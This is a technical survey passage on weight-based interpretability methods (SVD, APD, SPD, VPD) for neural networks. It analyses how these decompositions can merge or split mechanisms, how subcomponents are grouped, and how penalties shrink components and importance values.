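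SVD can fail even when the matrix has room for every mechanism. Take two mechanisms of equal strength, $u_1v_1^\top$ and $u_2v_2^\top$, whose output directions are perpendicular and whose input directions have a dot product of 0.1. In the basis of $u_1$ and $u_2$,

$$W W^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the eigenvectors are $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt2$. SVD therefore returns two components that each contain both mechanisms in equal parts, although the mechanisms themselves barely overlap. It gets close to the right answer only if their strengths differ by much more than the overlap.

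### Singular vectors of transformer weights

Despite this, the singular vectors of real models often look meaningful. Beren Millidge and Sid Black argued in 2022 that the singular value decompositions of transformer weight matrices are highly interpretable. Researchers usually interpret a singular vector by listing the tokens whose vectors are most similar to it. *Traveling Words* (2023) applies this method to the matrix that determines what an attention head copies from one position to another. Millidge and Black interpreted only the right singular vectors, while *Traveling Words* interprets both the left and right singular vectors, which gives a list of input tokens and a list of output tokens for each singular value.

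More heads were interpretable in the later layers. No head in layer 0 had an interpretable pattern, and only one in layer 5 did, with terms from politics and chemistry. In layer 11 most heads were interpretable, and most of the singular vectors in one of them concerned jobs or industries. The early layers may look worse because the method compares singular vectors with token vectors, which directions inside a network need not resemble until close to the output. Even a readable list of tokens doesn't show that the network uses one singular component at a time, and two topics in one head could mean two mechanisms or one that serves both.

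Later work interprets each pair of singular vectors more directly. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which studies CLIP, a model that matches images with text, treats one vector as the direction an attention head reads from, the other as the direction it writes to, and the singular value as the strength of the connection. *Beyond Components* (2025), by Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, extends SVD to MLP layers and adds a constant input so that the matrices can include the biases. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reviews this work and also cites Franco and colleagues, who studied how the singular vectors of the query-key matrices correspond to feature directions in the activations.

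SVD can thus reveal, with little compute, that one head does several things. But it uses only the matrix, and how the pieces of a matrix should be grouped depends on the inputs that occur and on how the rest of the network uses the result. Bushnaq and colleagues describe VPD as similar to an SVD that can have more pieces than the rank of the matrix and that groups weights by their downstream effects.

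### Why ablation cannot detect a merger

The learned methods can still merge mechanisms, because some sums of rank-one matrices have rank one themselves. If two circuits write to the same direction $u$, or read from the same direction $v$, then

$$u v_1^\top + u v_2^\top = u\,(v_1+v_2)^\top, \qquad u_1 v^\top + u_2 v^\top = (u_1+u_2)\,v^\top .$$

Two rank-one circuits can end up in a single rank-one subcomponent if they share an input or output direction, because their sum still has rank one. If they share neither, their sum has rank two, and one subcomponent cannot represent both.

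The importance penalty does not favor separating two mechanisms $A$ and $B$ that have merged into one subcomponent. The merged subcomponent is important whenever either mechanism is needed, so if $A$ and $B$ are never needed on the same input, the penalty is the same for one subcomponent as for two. If they are sometimes needed together, the penalty is lower for the merged subcomponent. For example, if $A$ is needed on 500 inputs, $B$ on 300, and both on 20 of these, two separate subcomponents are important 800 times in total and the merged one 780 times.

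The reconstruction terms do not penalize merging either, even with adversarially chosen masks. Suppose a decomposition with separate subcomponents $A$ and $B$ is mechanistically faithful, and we then add the two together. On an input that needs $A$, the merged subcomponent keeps a mask of 1, which leaves both circuits in place. On an input that needs neither, any mask multiplies both circuits by the same number. The separate decomposition already allowed both maskings, so merging only removes ablations from the test. At the extreme, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, one could declare the whole target model a single component, which would pass every ablation test without decomposing anything.

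The strict condition on ablations protects against splitting but not merging, which is the main difference between the two failures. To prevent merging, a method needs a separate measure of how simple a component is.

### Sixty-four circuits in eight pieces

The online post *Ping pong computation in superposition* gives a clear example. It shows how to pack many small circuits into one network if exactly one of them runs at a time.

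1. The neurons of each layer form blocks. The input consists of some data and two labels, which name an origin block and a target block.
2. The data start in the origin block. The label of the target block adds a large negative constant to every other block in the next layer, so ReLU sets those blocks to zero and only the target can respond.
3. The designer chooses the weights from origin to target freely, so every ordered pair of blocks can have a circuit of its own.
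4. In the following layer the data return from the target to the origin through another set of weights, and so on back and forth.

The chosen circuit runs without error because everything that could interfere with it is switched off. The construction saves neurons by alternating between a label with one neuron per block and a shorter binary label.

Bushnaq and colleagues consider a version with 64 rank-one circuits in layers of width 21, where groups of eight circuits share the same origin or target neurons. Eight blocks of one neuron each would fit this description, since they form 64 ordered pairs and leave some neurons for the labels. The circuit from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ is then a single weight, $w_{ij}\,e_j e_i^\top$, and the eight circuits that start at neuron $i$ add up to

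$$\sum_{j=1}^{8} w_{ij}\,e_j e_i^\top = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{8} w_{ij}\,e_j\Big)e_i^\top ,$$

which again has rank one. So 8 subcomponents can do the work of 64. Each input needs exactly one subcomponent either way, and the output is exact either way, since the seven superfluous weights lead to neurons that the negative constant has switched off. The importance penalty cannot tell the two decompositions apart. It cannot even settle which merger to prefer, because grouping the circuits by target neuron works as well as grouping them by origin.

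In the previous section, the output matrix with 50 neurons seemed better left undivided, even though 100 features passed through it. Here there is a good reason to divide, because when the 64 circuits are kept separate, every unimportant one either receives no input or writes to a neuron that is off, so removing any combination of them doesn't change the output. However, this network was designed by hand to make the point, so it doesn't show how often training produces circuits that share a direction so exactly.

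### Subcomponents with two roles

There is some evidence of merging in language models. In some VPD decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of subcomponents that took part in several unrelated computations, usually two. Which computation a subcomponent took part in depended on whether the incoming activations had a strongly positive or strongly negative dot product with the vector $V$. Bushnaq and colleagues call this "pathological bisemanticity" and say it partly motivated the frequency penalty. They don't report how many such subcomponents they found, so it's unclear how common these were or how many remain.

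Mechanisms can easily share a rank-one matrix, because it can write $+u$ for one group of inputs and $-u$ for another, and the rest of the network may use the two signals for different purposes.

Whether a better decomposition exists depends on the inputs. Let the subcomponent read only the first of two coordinates, $v = (1, 0)$, with inputs $(1, 0.5)$ for the first role and $(-1, 0.5)$ for the second. Then

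$$v = (0.5,\ 1) + (0.5,\ -1),$$

and the first piece gives 1 on the first role's input and 0 on the other, while the second piece gives 0 and −1. The roles separate cleanly. But if the inputs are exactly opposite, $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, no such division exists, because a linear map that is right for one is automatically right for the other. Both roles then need the whole subcomponent. A simplicity penalty can therefore remove some two-role subcomponents and not others, and in the inseparable case one may well say that the network has a single mechanism with two uses.

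### Mixed components in APD

In APD a component can have any rank, so one component can hold two mechanisms that have no direction in common. The penalty on singular values discourages this, because it applies to both mechanisms on every input that activates the component, even if the input uses only one of them.

In the toy model with 100 features and 50 neurons, Braun and colleagues found that some components held part of a second feature's computation. When they removed components at random, the errors formed two clusters instead of one. The higher cluster came from runs that had removed such a component while its second feature was active. When they instead always removed the components for the active features, such a component sometimes remained and made the error smaller than usual. This method detects leakage, where a feature's computation lies partly in its own component and partly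 in another. It would not detect a component that held two features completely, since that component would count as responsible for both.

More components represented two features when Braun and colleagues spread the same task over two layers of 25 neurons each. They suspected that better settings would help, such as a different choice of $k$, other loss functions or rank-one components. SPD later adopted rank-one components. A shortage of usable components may also have contributed to the merging. Many components stopped responding to any input during training, which is why APD started with 130 components for the 100 features in the one-layer model and with 200 in the two-layer model.

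Calling these components mixed assumes that the correct decomposition has one component per feature. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* casts doubt on this assumption for the one-layer model, so some of the mixing could be in the network itself rather than introduced by the decomposition.

### How the frequency penalty separates mechanisms

Any penalty that grows faster than in proportion to frequency would discourage mergers. For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues chose $f\log_2 f$, where $f$ is the fraction of positions on which a subcomponent is important. If it is important at $n$ of the $BT$ positions in a batch, then

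$$f\log_2 f = \frac{n}{BT}\big(\log_2 n - \log_2 BT\big).$$

The second term in the bracket is the same for every use of every subcomponent, so it only changes the strength of the importance penalty and can be absorbed into that penalty. Adding 1 inside the remaining logarithm keeps it finite for a subcomponent that is never important. The sum of $|g|^p$ replaces the count $n$, because a count gives the optimiser no gradient to follow. The result is the penalty in the VPD loss.

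For a batch of 1,024 tokens, and importances that are all 0 or 1, one can compare a subcomponent that is important on 512 tokens with two that are important on 256 tokens each:

| Penalty | One subcomponent, 512 tokens | Two subcomponents, 256 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Frequency | $\tfrac{512}{1024}\log_2 513 = 4.501$ | $2\cdot\tfrac{256}{1024}\log_2 257 = 4.003$ |
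| Sum, with frequency at half weight | 2.751 | 2.501 |

The importance penalty is the same whether the mechanisms are merged or separate, but the frequency penalty makes the total penalty about 9% lower when they are separate. In general, dividing the uses evenly among $k$ subcomponents lowers the frequency penalty by about $\log_2 k$ per use. For the ping-pong network, replacing the 8 merged circuits with 64 separate ones lowers it by 3 per use.

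Separating the mechanisms no longer lowers the penalty if they often act together. If the two subcomponents in the table coincided on more than about 41 of their 256 tokens, or 16%, the merged version would again have the lower penalty. If two mechanisms share a direction and one is important on every token, the penalty can never separate them, because adding the rarer mechanism to the constant one does not increase the penalty. Subcomponents that are almost always important are therefore an obvious place to look for mergers. VPD's model has two in the second layer's attention, important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as one general behaviour of attending to recent tokens.

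In the online discussion of the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that VPD would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer that are all used at every position, or circuits whose use is perfectly correlated. If two circuits are always important together, a decomposition can mix them up even if they don't share a direction, because it can replace their two rank-one matrices with two others that have the same sum without changing either penalty. The two SVD components of the pentagon are arbitrary for the same reason.

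### A description-length argument for the penalty

The logarithm has a justification in terms of the number of bits that a description of the network takes. A computer stores each subcomponent with finite precision. With $b$ bits per number, the rounding error has a size of about $\delta = a_1 2^{-b}$. Suppose that this error raises the KL divergence by $a_2\delta^m$ at each position where the subcomponent is important, for some whole number $m$, and does nothing elsewhere. To keep the total increase over $n$ uses below a limit $\epsilon$, one needs

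$$n\,a_2\,\delta^m < \epsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b > \frac{1}{m}\log_2 n + \text{constant}.$$

A subcomponent used twice as many times needs $1/m$ more bits per number, so the total number of bits needed to describe the important subcomponents again on every input includes a term proportional to $n\log_2 n$.

The argument assumes that unimportant subcomponents have no effect, which the random-mask results for the language model contradict. It also assumes that a rounding error of a given size does about the same damage for every subcomponent and at every position where that subcomponent is important. And it leaves out the bits needed to name a subcomponent, which increase with the length of the list. (Bushnaq and colleagues do count these bits when they group subcomponents afterwards, a step that can also merge mechanisms.) They say that they arrived at the formula largely by trial,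 and that they lack a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. The better argument for the formula is that, in their experience, setting the coefficient too low tends to give fewer subcomponents, each involved in too many things, as one would expect if the penalty prevents mergers.

### What stops the penalty from splitting too far

As with the lookup table, only the reconstruction terms keep the frequency penalty from splitting subcomponents until each is used for only one input. They don't prevent splits that leave the reconstruction error unchanged.

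Imagine a mechanism that responds to opening brackets by reading the first of two coordinates, $v = (1, 0)$. The second coordinate tells the context apart, so that a bracket gives the activation $(1, 1)$ in computer code and $(1, -1)$ in ordinary prose. The mechanism ignores the second coordinate, but a decomposition could still write

$$v = (0.5,\ 0.5) + (0.5,\ -0.5).$$

The first piece gives 1 in code and 0 in prose, and the second does the reverse. The two add up to the original, each input requires only one of them, and no permitted mask changes the output. The frequency penalty is lower for the two pieces than for the original, even though the network has a single bracket mechanism. The arithmetic is the same for the two-role subcomponent, where splitting was correct. VPD cannot distinguish the two cases from the weights and these inputs alone.

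Real activations are rarely as tidy as those in the bracket example, and with the published coefficients, even a small increase in reconstruction error can cancel the benefit of a split. Splitting a mechanism that is used at every position into two equal halves lowers the frequency term by 1, which reduces the loss by 0.0001 after multiplying by the coefficient of $10^{-4}$. The two reconstruction terms have a weight of 0.5 each, so the split raises the total loss if it increases the average KL divergence by more than 0.0001 under both random and adversarial masks. The final training values of these divergences were 0.24 and 0.57. If the second coordinate in the bracket example varied much within code or prose, the unused piece would contribute to the output whenever a mask left it in, and a small effect on the predictions would outweigh the reduction. The penalty is also too weak to separate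 a genuine merger if separation makes reconstruction even slightly worse.

### Looking for mergers in the examples

Ablation cannot detect mergers, so the available checks use the inputs on which a subcomponent is important. The simplest check is to sort these inputs by the sign of the subcomponent's activation, $\lVert U\rVert\, V^\top x$, where $x$ is the matrix's input vector. It is arbitrary which group is positive, but a difference in meaning between the two groups suggests that the subcomponent has two roles.

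Bushnaq and colleagues use a language model to label each subcomponent in eight words. The model receives up to 30 passages in which the subcomponent's importance exceeds 0.1, each with the importance and the signed activation, and a note that the two signs may correspond to distinct roles. Because the passages are a random sample, they can easily miss a rare role. If a role accounts for 5% of the uses, a sample of 30 contains no example of it in 21% of cases and at most one in 55%. Drawing equal numbers of passages from each sign would solve this for roles of opposite sign, but not for roles that share a sign. The ping-pong circuits share a sign, because all eight in a group can read the same positive number from the same neuron.

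Intruder detection tests whether the inputs that activate a subcomponent have something in common. A language model is given several of these inputs and one intruder that does not activate the subcomponent, and has to pick out the intruder. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time, which corresponds to four genuine examples and one intruder. Bushnaq and colleagues report that VPD's scores are much higher when they count only importances above 0.1. With this cut-off, VPD is competitive with transcoders trained layer by layer and does better than transcoders trained on the model's final output.

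They justify the cut-off by noting that raising it from 0 to 0.1 increases the cross-entropy only from 2.94 to 2.95. The discarded cases therefore contribute little on average, but so would a rare second role. If that role's importance tends to be low, the cut-off removes the examples that would reveal it.

The test is also lenient towards subcomponents with exactly two roles, for instance when the two roles are equally common and an ideal judge looks for the example with no partner.

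- All four genuine examples come from the same role with probability 1/8, and the judge finds the intruder.
- They divide two and two with probability 3/8. The intruder is then the only one without a partner, and the judge finds it again.
- They divide three and one with probability 1/2, which leaves two candidates and an even chance.

A subcomponent that merges two equally common roles has an expected score of 75% on the intruder test, far above guessing. If one role accounts for only 10% of the uses, the expected score rises to 85%. With eight equally common roles, it would be about 32%. High intruder scores are therefore good evidence against subcomponents that respond to many unrelated things, but only weak evidence against subcomponents with two roles. Running the test separately on positive and negative activations would be more informative, because a subcomponent with one role for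 each sign would score higher on each group than on the two combined.

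## Grouping rank-one pieces into whole mechanisms

SPD and VPD split each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, so a mechanism of rank $r$ inside one matrix needs at least $r$ subcomponents, and a mechanism that spans several matrices needs at least one in each. Recovering a mechanism that has several subcomponents then requires grouping them.

In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues could group subcomponents by eye because they knew the mechanisms of their toy models, whereas nobody knows the groups in a language model in advance. One of the toy models computes functions of 102 features with 51 neurons spread over three layers. SPD found one subcomponent per feature in each layer's input matrix, making 102 groups of three. The subcomponents of the three output matrices were all important together and formed one group of rank 51.

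### Why the cut is arbitrary

The 2 by 2 identity matrix shows the problem. For any two perpendicular unit vectors $v$ and $w$ in the plane,

$$I = v v^\top + w w^\top .$$

Rotating both vectors by the same angle gives two different pieces with the same sum. The cosine similarity of the pieces $vv^\top$ and $v'v'^\top$ is $(v\cdot v')^2$, or $\cos^2\varphi$ if the angle between $v$ and $v'$ is $\varphi$. If the two bases are 45 degrees apart, any piece from one has a similarity of 0.5 with any piece from the other, even though both are perfect decompositions of the same mechanism. The similarity falls further as the rank grows. For a 50-dimensional identity and two random bases, a piece's best match has an average similarity of only about 0.13.

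The freedom is even larger than a rotation. If a mechanism is $UV^\top$ with rank $r$, then every invertible $r \times r$ matrix $A$ gives another valid set of $r$ pieces, because

$$UV^\top = (UA)(VA^{-\top})^\top .$$

The importance penalty is the same for every $A$, as long as all the pieces are important whenever the network uses the mechanism. Only ablations on other inputs distinguish between choices of $A$, because large pieces that nearly cancel do damage when a mask removes one of them. This is why the 50 subcomponents that SPD found in the output matrix of the compressed-computation model look noisy. Bushnaq and colleagues write that these subcomponents "need not align with any particular basis".

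The importance penalty sometimes favours certain bases, but that doesn't make them meaningful. In the toy model with an identity matrix between its two steps, the identity receives inputs along the five corners of a pentagon if one feature is active at a time. The two pieces can be chosen so that each ignores a different corner. Inputs at those two corners then need one piece and inputs at the other three need both, so the average is 1.6 pieces instead of 2. Any two of the five corners work equally well, so a single mechanism has ten equally good bases. A label for one such piece describes a choice of axes, because only the sum of the pieces is the same in every basis.

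### How VPD forms groups

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues give an explicit method for grouping rank-one pieces. It follows an idea from the APD paper, in which Braun and colleagues treat a rank-two component as two rank-one matrices that always act together, and ask which grouping gives the shortest description of the network.

1. They round every importance above 0.01 to 1 and all others to 0. A group counts as important at a position if at least one of its members is.
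2. They count the positions $s_i$ in a batch at which each group $i$ is important, and for every pair of groups they count how often the two act together.
3. They assign a cost to the whole grouping, where $k$ is the number of groups and $r_i$ is the rank of group $i$, added up over its matrices:
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i).$$
4. Starting with every subcomponent in a group of its own, they compute how each possible merger of two groups would change the cost. They rank the pairs from the largest saving downwards and draw one at random, with a probability proportional to $e^{-0.2J}$ for the pair in position $J$, counting from zero.
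5. They repeat this until one group is left. Then they go back to the step at which the change in cost crossed zero and keep the groups from that step.

In the cost function, $\log_2 k$ is the number of bits needed to name one of $k$ groups, and the term with $\alpha$ accounts for describing the group's matrices. Merging groups leaves fewer to name, but all the members of the merged group must be described whenever any one of them is important. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much description counts relative to naming.

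The procedure draws pairs at random because always merging the best pair can lead to a poor final grouping. At each step, the best pair has an 18% chance of being drawn, and the best five have a combined chance of 63%. However, the procedure never undoes a merger, even one that results from an unlucky draw. Random draws also mean that the change in cost can turn positive at one step and negative again at the next, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't specify which sign change counts.

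### When a merger lowers the cost

Take two subcomponents that are each important at $n$ positions, and let $q$ be the share of these at which the other is important too. Separately, they cost $2n(\log_2 k + \alpha)$. Once merged, they form a group of rank two that is important wherever either of them is, at $(2-q)n$ positions. If $k$ is large enough for $k-1$ and $k$ to be interchangeable, the merger lowers the cost when

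$$(2-q)\,n\,(\log_2 k + 2\alpha) < 2n\,(\log_2 k + \alpha)
\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad
\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}.$$

With 10,000 groups, $\log_2 k$ is 13.3, and the limits are:

| Co-activation $q$ | Merger lowers the cost if $\alpha$ is below |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 0.9 | 59.8 |
| 0.99 | 658 |

The grouping depends heavily on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the method groups subcomponents that share a tenth of their uses, while at $\alpha = 60$ it keeps even a pair that shares nine tenths separate.

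Bushnaq and colleagues give the same condition, but it doesn't follow from their formulas as printed. Their expression for the change in cost contains a joint count for the two groups, which they first define as the number of positions where both are important. With that definition, the change for the two subcomponents above would be

$$-n(2-q)\log_2 k - 2n(1-q)\,\alpha ,$$

which is always negative, and most negative for $q = 0$. The procedure would merge everything, starting with common subcomponents that never act together. The published condition follows only if the joint count means positions where either group is important, which also fits the definition of a group's importance in step 1. The slip is presumably only in the notation, but anyone who implements the method from the paper has to correct it.

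### How grouping can itself merge or split

The cost uses raw co-activation and doesn't correct for overlap that would occur by chance. If two unrelated subcomponents are each important at 90% of positions, each is also important at about 90% of the positions where the other is, so they merge at any $\alpha$ below about 60. Co-activation is therefore almost no evidence of whether subcomponents belong together when they are nearly always important.

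Rare subcomponents have a different problem, which the simple condition hides because it treats $k-1$ as $k$. Each merger leaves one group fewer to name, which shortens every name in the batch by about $1.44/k$ bits, including the names of groups that have nothing to do with the merger. Merging two subcomponents that never act together adds $2\alpha n$ to the cost. This is less than the total saving on names if

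$$n < \frac{0.72}{\alpha}\times(\text{average number of uses per group}).$$

At $\alpha = 6.6$, two unrelated subcomponents merge if both are used less than about 11% as often as the average. VPD's language model may well have many subcomponents this rare, because the average alive subcomponent is important at 2.1% of positions, but a mean importance of one in a million is enough to count as alive. Some of the final groups could therefore consist of rare subcomponents with nothing in common. A code that gives frequent groups shorter names would largely prevent this. Merging two unrelated, equally frequent subcomponents would then save only one bit per use, and would not lower the objective for any $\alpha$ above 1.

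Grouping can also leave a single mechanism split. If the 2 by 2 identity receives only inputs at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, a horizontal and a vertical piece are each important on three of the four inputs, and both are important on two. Their co-activation is 2/3, and with 10,000 groups they stay separate if $\alpha$ is above 13.3. If the two pieces are rotated by 22.5 degrees, both are important on all four inputs, and they merge at any $\alpha$. Whether grouping recovers the mechanism therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of basis, which grouping was supposed to make irrelevant. The importance penalty makes the split more likely here because it is lower for the horizontal and vertical pieces, which use fewer subcomponents per input.

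### Limits of co-activation at one position

The method compares importances only at the same position in the text, although attention connects different positions. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Its key subcomponents work at the earlier position and its query subcomponents at the later one. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the two might never be important at the same position, in which case the counts would provide no evidence that they form one mechanism.

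Because VPD groups subcomponents only after training, it tests the members of a mechanism separately. If two subcomponents of one mechanism cancel on some input, VPD has to mark both as important, even though a single mask shared by the pair would leave the output unchanged at any value. This test is stricter than necessary for whole mechanisms, and it can make a group look important on inputs where it isn't. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether this causes substantial problems in practice.

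They also say they did not search carefully for a good $\alpha$. They rarely used the groups, because they could usually interpret single subcomponents. Grouping raised the similarity between runs with different seeds only from 0.28 to 0.32. The published evidence for VPD is therefore mostly about single subcomponents and does little to show whether the groups are right.

### Co-activation compared with gradients

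Pieces can also be grouped by criteria other than co-activation. The most direct comparison of criteria is William Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an undated page on Goodfire's site for sharing experiments. It shows no sign of peer review and wrongly expands VPD as "variational" parameter decomposition, so its details warrant some caution. In its favour, Mayner chose the methods and the success criterion in advance, and the result contradicted his prediction.

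He took finished decompositions of toy models and changed only the affinity, which measures how strongly two subcomponents seem to belong together. Co-activation compares the inputs on which the two subcomponents are important. Fisher cosine, the alternative he favoured, compares how small changes to each subcomponent would affect the network's output. Another measure, K-FAC, is an approximation from optimisation research that combines gradients of the output with the activations entering each matrix.

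The models were 20 published decompositions, 15 from SPD and 5 from VPD, of networks like the three-layer one above, whose correct groups are known. He scored each grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how closely two groupings match in which items they put together. A perfect match scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0.

| Affinity | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Co-activation, unrounded importances | 0.992 |
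| Co-activation, rounded at 0.1 | 0.976 |
| Co-activation, rounded at 0.01 | 0.761 |
| K-FAC | 0.248 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.012 |

Co-activation clearly works best on these models. The drop at the 0.01 cut-off matters because VPD's grouping uses that cut-off. However, the confidence interval for the difference from unrounded importances is wide, from −0.68 to 0.

However, the test was fairly easy for co-activation. In these toy models, the subcomponents for a feature are important when the feature is present and rarely otherwise. Mayner also scored the groupings at the correct number of groups, which VPD's method has to find through $\alpha$. He excluded all ten output matrices of the VPD models because they failed a quality check, so the VPD test only required matching input subcomponents across two layers, not reassembling a higher-rank mechanism within one matrix.

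Co-activation did no better than chance on 27 decompositions that Mayner constructed with known groups, while Fisher cosine scored 0.36 and K-FAC 0.31. Mayner warns against concluding that Fisher cosine and K-FAC are better in general, because the importances in these cases carried no usable information about the groups. But the result does show that grouping by co-activation can fail completely if the importance function is poor.

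He then compared the affinities on the language model from the VPD paper. He had planned to choose the settings and run the final test on separate documents, but the data had no document labels, so he wrote a new protocol that used separate text sequences instead. Since the correct groups are unknown, he measured how much the model's predictions changed when only some of the groups were in place. With 1,024 groups, co-activation did better than a control that ignored direction, and the control did better than both gradient methods, K-FAC and Fisher cosine.

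Further tests on closing brackets and possessive pronouns also favoured co-activation. Removing the groups it selected lowered the probability of the correct answer more, and restoring only those groups recovered more of it. On one prompt, removal lowered the log-probability of a closing bracket by 18.3 nats, compared with 5.7 for K-FAC. But a model that guessed uniformly among its 50,277 tokens would lose at most 10.8 nats, so removing these groups did far more than take away the ability to close brackets. On the bracket test, removing co-activation groups also damaged predictions on unrelated text much more than removing groups from another gradient-based affinity. Groups that are too large and include components many tasks need would produce the same pattern. The results support co-activation over the tested alternatives, but they don't rule out that it merges too much.

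### Avoiding the grouping step

Some proposals would make grouping less necessary. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) describes a method that searches for low-rank directions in the space of all weights, so one direction can span several matrices from the start. It looks for directions such that, on each input, a few are enough to reconstruct the gradient of the output's distance from a baseline. Like APD, the method relies on gradients, so it may misjudge the effect of removing a mechanism entirely.

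The SPD paper suggests that a subcomponent could have one rank-one piece in every matrix of the network. This would remove the need to group across layers, but the 2 by 2 identity would still need two subcomponents. The VPD paper proposes forming the groups during training so that members of a group can share a mask. This would remove the extra strictness of ablating them separately, but a wrong group formed early could influence which subcomponents the method learns.

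## Weights and importance values that come out too small

A component can point in the right direction and still be too small. The usual cause is a penalty on size. Suppose a weight has the value $w$, a component tries to match it with the value $a$, and training minimises

$$(w-a)^2 + \lambda\,|a| .$$

For positive $w$ and $a$, the loss $(w-a)^2 + \lambda a$ has slope $-2(w-a)+\lambda$ with respect to $a$, which is zero at $a = w - \lambda/2$. If $w$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, the best value of $a$ is zero. With $w = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the best value is 0.9. This gives a loss of 0.19, made up of 0.01 in error and 0.18 in penalty, while an exact match gives a loss of 0.2, all of it penalty. Some shrinkage always lowers the loss because the squared error is flat at its minimum, so a small step from $w$ toward zero adds almost no error but reduces the penalty at the full rate.

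The same calculation applies to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If training penalises the size of each direction's activation, every active direction comes out too weak. The lost amount is missing from the autoencoder's reconstruction, but weight components must add up to the original weights, so whatever one component loses is added to another component or to the remainder.

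### The L2 ratio in toy models

MMCS ignores length, so Braun and colleagues used a second measure alongside it in the APD paper, the mean L2 ratio. For each of the $m$ columns of $W$, it takes the component whose column $j$ points most nearly the same way, and compares the lengths:

$$\mathrm{ML2R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\lVert P_{c(j),:,j}\rVert}{\lVert W_{:,j}\rVert},$$

where $c(j)$ is the best-matching component for column $j$. A ratio of 1 means that the lengths agree on average. The results for the toy model of superposition, with and without an identity matrix in the middle, are:

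| Toy model | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.893 ± 0.004 | 0.993 ± 0.002 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.935 ± 0.001 | 1.010 ± 0.007 |
| 5 features, with identity | – | 0.992 ± 0.010 |
| 40 features, with identity | – | 1.031 ± 0.001 |

SPD's components are much closer to the right size, although the largest of its four errors is an excess of 3.1%.

At a ratio of 0.893, the output shrinks by a larger proportion than the weights do, because this network applies $W$ twice and then subtracts a constant. In the idealised pentagon, the target model returns 0.69 for a single active feature, while the shrunken component on its own returns $0.893^2 - 0.31 = 0.49$.

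### Where APD's missing weight went

Braun and colleagues observed that the APD components of the toy model still added up to $W$, so the missing tenth of each column must be in other components. At first sight, shrinking a component should not lower the total penalty on singular values, since the penalty also applies to those other components whenever they are active.

The pentagon shows how shrinking the components can still lower the penalty. Let each of the five components keep 89.3% of its own column and hold 2.7% of each of the other four, so that the total is unchanged. Each component then has two singular values, 0.894 and 0.042. They add up to 0.936, compared with 1 for a component that holds only its own column. With exponent 1, which Braun and colleagues used for this model, the penalty therefore falls by about 6%. It falls because the columns are in superposition. In two dimensions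 the four fragments have to share directions, so they add less to the penalty together than they would separately. If the five columns were perpendicular, each component would have one singular value of 0.893 and four of 0.027, which add up to 1, and moving the weight would not lower the penalty.

Braun and colleagues also suspect interference between features. The features interfere with one another in the target model's output, and APD trains the active components to reproduce that output, interference included, so each component might learn small amounts of the other mechanisms. Either cause would leave the same traces of other mechanisms' columns in a component. Training without the penalty on singular values would help to tell the two apart, because only interference could then cause the traces.

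Some weights were missing entirely from their component when Braun and colleagues decomposed a two-layer network they had built by hand. The network adds up four trigonometric functions, each computed by its own ten neurons and switched on by its own control bit. Even in the run they show, one of the better ones out of many, one component had lost its output weights in the second layer and another had lost them in the first, apparently to other components. They suggest that the penalty may penalize weights that are alone in a layer too heavily, though they also found APD hard to train on this network. The arithmetic supports the first suggestion. All the neurons write to a single output, so the output weights of two functions add up to a rank-one matrix. If each set has norm 1, this matrix has a singular value of 1.41, while the singular values of the two separate matrices add up to 2.

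The toy model with 100 features and 50 neurons also had shrunken components, but Braun and colleagues attribute much of this to $k$, the average number of components that APD keeps active per input. Inputs have one active feature on average, and they set $k$ to 1.28 so that a batch would almost never contain more active features than active components. A batch of 2,048 inputs therefore has about 2,048 active features but 2,621 active components, and APD uses the extra components to hold parts of computations that one component could do alone.

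A check of this used inputs with one active feature and allowed only one active component. The error was large for a noticeable minority of features, though it was low for all of them at the usual $k$. The affected features tended to be those for which APD normally activated more components. The size penalty doesn't explain this, because with the exponent of 0.9 used here, splitting a singular value into two active halves raises the penalty by 7%.

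Lowering $k$ to 1 reduced the number of affected features, but more components then held two features in full. In the two-layer version of the model, restricting components to rank one in each layer almost removed the problem, even with $k$ at 1.28.

### Shrinkage in the importance values

SPD penalises a subcomponent's importance rather than its size, and an important subcomponent still needs its full size to perform its function. Bushnaq and colleagues argue in the SPD paper that this avoids a conflict in APD, where one loss term shrinks components while another requires them to add up to the target weights.

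However, the importance values can shrink in their turn. Take a weight of 1 with importance $g$, and let the error be the square of whatever the mask removes. With masks drawn uniformly between $g$ and 1, the average error is $(1-g)^2/3$. If the importance penalty has a coefficient of 0.1, training minimises

$$\frac{(1-g)^2}{3} + 0.1\,g^p .$$

The network uses this weight in full, so the right answer is $g = 1$. Near that point the error is flat again and the penalty has a slope of $0.1p$, so the best $g$ is always below 1:

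| Exponent $p$ | Slope of the penalty at $g=1$ | Best $g$ | Best $g$ if the weight matters less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

In the last column, removing the weight does only 30% as much damage, and its importance is lower even though the network still uses all of it. An importance of 0.5 can therefore mean either that the network needs half of a subcomponent or that it uses the whole subcomponent for something that affects the output only slightly.

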